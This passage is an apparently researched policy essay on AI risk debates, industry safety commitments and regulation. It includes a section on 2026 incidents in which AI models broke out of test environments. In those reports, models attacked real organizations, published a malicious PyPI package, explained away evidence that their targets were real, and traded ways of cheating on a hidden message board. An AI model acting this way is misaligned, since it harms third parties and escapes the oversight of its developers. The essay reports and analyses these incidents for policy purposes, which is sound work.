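| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

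An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values. Only the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

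This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weak evidence about Brennan and colleagues' claim about policy, which is that fear of extinction became the central concern in 2023 and often drew officials away from enforcing existing laws. Legislatures have a fixed number of hearing days and regulators have a fixed staff, so one concern can displace another in policy even when voters hold both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. Brennan and colleagues do not offer a direct test, which would compare hearings, budgets and enforcement cases before and after 2023.

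Brennan and colleagues' main example is a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, about people whom faulty and discriminatory AI had already harmed. They present it as a counterpoint to a summit dominated by existential risk. But in the same speech Harris called the existential threats profound and said they demanded global action, so it also shows a politician taking up both subjects at once. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, covered both escaped AI models and protests against data centers in its newsletter *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

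Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that they had not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. These findings make it less likely that extinction warnings are crowding other issues out of public debate, and they give people who fear extinction a practical reason to work with people who campaign on present harms.

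### Safety in the engineering sense

Brennan and colleagues argue that people discussing AGI tend to overlook the expertise of those who use AI or live with its effects, and treat them as bystanders to a great transformation. Nurses, for example, want a say in how hospitals adopt AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Heidy Khlaaf and Myers West make a related complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025). They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of loosening the meaning of "safety", and they want stricter safety rules for AI, especially in the military.

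The argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In Starr's scheme, engineers estimate how likely a technology is to harm people and how badly. The public, through elected representatives and regulators, sets a threshold for how much of that risk to accept, and engineers then have to show that the system stays below it. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life, and a design target far below that. Starr saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts set the threshold as well as measuring the risk.

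Safety engineers express such thresholds in numbers. Under a common scale called Safety Integrity Levels, a protective system at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most once in 10,000 times. To show that a system meets its target, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

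Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies use terms from safety engineering and cybersecurity without meeting the requirements behind them. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when the target should come first and the case should show that the system meets it. In other frameworks, companies promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds, but AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful answers. They also test models on general puzzles and exams rather than for a specific use, whereas no aviation regulator would certify a "generic" vehicle without knowing what it was for.

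Loose standards matter most where AI helps choose targets. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli military algorithm that used cell tower data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. They conclude that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present", so they object to companies deciding which dangers count and how many deaths are acceptable, rather than to strong language about danger.

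That objection is strong, and many people who fear extinction could accept it. Demanding numbers and a named use would expose vague promises about catastrophe as well as about targeting. The paper is less fair about who is lowering the standards. Khlaaf and West say that "AI safety" proponents use the arms race and existential risk to speed up military adoption, which fits some of the people they cite but not those who want development to stop. They also quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future won't be won "by hand-wringing about safety". They blame the companies' redefinitions for making safety sound dispensable, but Vance was rejecting the warnings.

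There are two further problems. First, Khlaaf and West write that neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike their training data. That claim is too strong after the proofs of 2026. Their narrower point still holds, because a model that proves a great theorem may still misread an unfamiliar battlefield, and safety depends on such failures. Second, by their own account, agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, but AI companies release new models every few months.

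Khlaaf and West also say that ascribing autonomy to AI models is speculative and that companies confuse safety with a system's intent. The events of 2026 made it much harder to leave a model's own behavior out of a safety assessment.

### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that models in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control, though the immediate damage was limited. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It later found a fourth incident.

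Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in October that the companies were to blame for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols, according to the institute's summary of a *New York Times* article. Much of the evidence supports this. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had set up a secret message board to trade ways of cheating, as The Washington Post reported in *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

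In July, Anthropic had given a similar explanation, calling its incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. Anthropic now says the models also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, adding clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

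Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued.

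Milanov's reading and Anthropic's conflict less than they seem to. Milanov's explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's September findings concern what the models did once they were connected. Better security is a less complete answer to the other cases. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

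None of this amounts to the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents and no attempt to hide evidence. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, down from about 80 percent. Even the lower rate exceeds the 10 percent failure rate allowed for a protective system at the lowest level of the standards Khlaaf and West defend. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic built the simulation to provoke bad behavior. But it suggests that engineers might treat such a model as an unreliable component that needs strong barriers around it, whatever the cause of its behavior.

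The incidents also bear on who counts as an expert. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's four cases comes from Anthropic, which searched about 481 million of its own transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is conducting an independent investigation under an initial eight-week agreement with the company. Brennan and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence. Yet it took alignment researchers to discover that Mythos 5 kept attacking when the clues changed. A standard security audit would probably have stopped after finding the open connection. Under Starr's division of labor, those researchers would still measure the risk, but their employers would no longer decide how much of it everyone else has to accept.

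## Voluntary commitments and the case for enforceable rules

In the United States, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable, within limits set by their own public promises. The best-known promises date from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

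The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the companies promised. They would test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, share information about risks, guard their model weights against theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also find ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on major new models, study risks such as bias, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

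The administration called the voluntary commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Brennan and colleagues argue that the AI industry "shouldn't be grading its own homework". A company that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result and also chooses the tests. Asked about their progress after a year, the companies described steps such as internal testing against cyberattacks, but could not show that any of these had reduced the underlying risk. Brennan and colleagues add that the companies concentrated on dangers like bioweapons and ignored privacy, copyright and the exploitation of workers. The objection to self-assessment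 is fair, although an outside auditor would also struggle to prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

Their other example is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI explained that the model "isn't at the frontier". The commitments left room for that excuse because they covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which in July 2023 included GPT-4. If the frontier stays where it was that month, OpenAI had committed to publishing a report, but if it moves as models improve, a company can keep releasing models just below it without reporting on any of them. Nobody had the authority to decide which reading was right.

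In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest at 13.

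| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares information with government | 2 |
| Tests for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell the product. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

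The scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. A company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The study therefore better supports the claim that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept their commitments than the claim that companies broke them. That is still a good argument for compulsory disclosure, though Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet on whether mandatory rules work better.

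### What happened to SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and that independent experts should audit them. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It did not require a license, but developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year.

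OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them but left out smaller models used in risky settings.

OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. But Congress had passed no such rules, so defeating the state bill left the companies' promises in place. Myers West made a similar complaint about a later OpenAI policy paper, in remarks to the *Guardian* that the AI Now Institute reposted in April 2026. She said the paper "has a lot of the sounds of wanting more regulatory oversight", but the company had lobbied successfully for an administration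 hostile to regulation.

### Bans compared with audits

Brennan and colleagues propose an alternative that builds on the bright-line rules and the burden of proof in *Confronting Tech Power*. Companies, including those that only use AI, would have to prove at every stage that their systems work as claimed and are not harmful. Regulators would start by vigorously enforcing existing laws. The AI Now Institute drew up this program in 2023 with two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech.

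The proposed bans cover emotion detection, "social scoring" of people by their behavior, AI denial of health insurance claims, and the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages. Brennan and colleagues share the 2023 report's distrust of audits. They add that audits need skilled regulators and that some harms cannot be addressed by any safeguard.

Suppose a delivery company tracks which drivers accept badly paid jobs late at night, then starts offering those drivers less. If the law only required an audit, the company could continue. The auditor would need access to the software and a standard to judge it by, most likely whether it paid women or minorities less. Software that found the lowest wage each driver would accept, whatever their race or sex, could pass. If the law banned using surveillance data to set pay, an inspector would only have to show that the company had used the data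 that way.

The ban would need a definition of surveillance data. Employers have long paid people by measured output, and a warehouse scanner that counts packages also tracks the person holding it. If the law exempts output data, companies will label more of their data as output, but without an exemption the law could outlaw ordinary sales commissions. Inspectors would still have to find out what data the pay software uses, and some workers would lose bonuses they liked, such as those for safe driving. Even so, a ban suits this case better than an audit, because the drivers lose most when the software works as intended.

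Other items on the list are less clear-cut. A rule that AI cannot deny insurance claims, for example, might or might not apply when a person signs a denial that software recommended.

### Deleting the model

A fine does little if the company can keep the model it built with illegally obtained data. Brennan and colleagues therefore favor algorithmic deletion, in which a regulator makes a company delete the data and any models trained on it.

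The FTC used this remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had told people that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and used faces from users' pictures to develop face recognition software for business customers. In a settlement that included no fine, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos of former users, the face data it had taken without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

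Deletion would be much harder to apply to a foundation model. If a small part of the training data was illegal, the regulator would have to choose between destroying a model that thousands of businesses rely on and letting the developer keep it. Deletion also comes too late once a developer has published the weights, because other people hold copies. It is therefore a much less credible threat against OpenAI or Google than against a company like Everalbum.

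The Everalbum case also shows that a promise can have legal force without a new law. The FTC could act because the company had misled customers about what it was doing.

### What AI regulators could take from drug approval

In the United States, a company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

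The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which Myers West and Kak introduce, examines which parts of FDA regulation could apply to AI. It puts most weight on control of access to the market, because a company that cannot sell without approval has a strong reason to cooperate, while a rich company can budget for fines. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion over claims that it had designed addictive products that harmed children. Kak likewise said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that fines and lawsuits after the harm were not enough.

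The study also recommends testing whether AI works. Debates about AI policy tend to focus on risks and assume the benefits, but the FDA weighs the two together, so it can approve a dangerous drug for a deadly disease. The agency and the manufacturer agree on what will count as success, such as a smaller tumor. A hospital regulator could similarly decide what a diagnostic AI must achieve before anyone sells it. Besides protecting people, such tests would produce knowledge about the products. Myers West and Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

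But the AI Now Institute concedes that the approach fits finished applications much better than foundation models. A drug treats a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can list the harms in advance. In the study, the institute suggests that financial regulation, which Kak and West had already drawn on in 2023, may be a better guide, but it takes no position on whether the country needs a new AI agency.

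This concession weakens the demand that companies prove their systems harmless at every stage. For a foundation model, a regulator could realistically require at most thorough testing, a record of the training data, and disclosure of the risks the developer knows about or cannot assess. These requirements are useful, but they fall well short of proving that a model is harmless.

### The costs of regulating

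Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two advocates of light regulation whom the study quotes, call an FDA for algorithms a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They are right that approval would slow AI development, because developers update models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Each delay would hold back the benefits along with the risks. Myers West and Kak acknowledge that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition. This is a problem for their goal of weakening the largest companies, which can most easily afford approval. But the objection carries little weight against narrow bans. Forbidding emotion detection at work, for example, would not delay a model that helps find new drugs.

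A related complaint is that every state could write different rules. According to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, Thierer and others urged a House subcommittee in September 2025 to override state AI laws. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the prospect to the many tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. One federal standard would solve this problem, but McDaniel reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might not do it quickly. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, companies would again be bound mainly by their own promises.

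Regulators may also lack the money and staff to judge the proof they demand. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC, which has done much of the policing of AI, had $430 million in 2023. Brennan and colleagues report that only the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were known to have in-house staff able to investigate AI, and that both teams had shrunk significantly. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but the AI Now Institute warns in its study that this makes the agency answer to the companies it regulates.

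### Laws and pledges since 2025

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

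SB 53 turned some of the 2023 promises into legal duties. The law defines frontier models by the amount of computing used in training, so a developer can no longer skip a report because it does not consider its model to be at the frontier. (The AI Now Institute had criticized the same threshold in 2024 for ignoring how people use a model.) But companies still write their own frameworks and run their own tests, and the law does not require an outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

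The federal government has continued to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a safety accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign this one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

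The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

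The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments and partly settles who would do the auditing, but the companies hire the auditors and the standards are internal. It also has no penalties, while California has penalties but doesn't require auditors. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would combine auditors with penalties.

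The FTC has begun to test how far existing law can reach. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Brennan and colleagues put this kind of enforcement first, though the agency had announced no result by early December. But the FTC has its clearest case when a company has misled people, as with Everalbum. If a developer describes a dangerous model honestly, the agency would have to show that releasing it was unfair to consumers, which is usually harder.

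### Where safety advocates and AI Now part

People who fear a catastrophe from AI want many of the same rules as the AI Now Institute does. Both want independent testing, compulsory disclosure and the burden of proof placed on developers, and neither would exempt the companies that build foundation models. Both could have objected when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

Safety advocates and the AI Now Institute disagree about what should trigger a rule. Safety advocates usually start from what a model can do or how much computing went into it. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, whom the institute quotes, proposed requiring a government license to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The institute worries that licenses would favor the established companies. It starts from how people use a system and whom it affects, so it would regulate even a simple program that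 sets wages. A computing threshold would miss that program, but a list of banned uses would not stop a model that broke into computer systems without anyone asking it to.

They would also learn different things from testing whether AI works. A tool that claims to read emotions might be kept off the market by such a test alone. A model that is very good at hacking would pass easily, but safety advocates worry about it because it is so capable.

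The timing of a rule also matters. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a regulator that only approved products for sale would not have prevented them. The FDA is again a precedent, since a company generally needs its permission before testing a new drug on people. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to show that a test environment is secure before putting a dangerous model in it.
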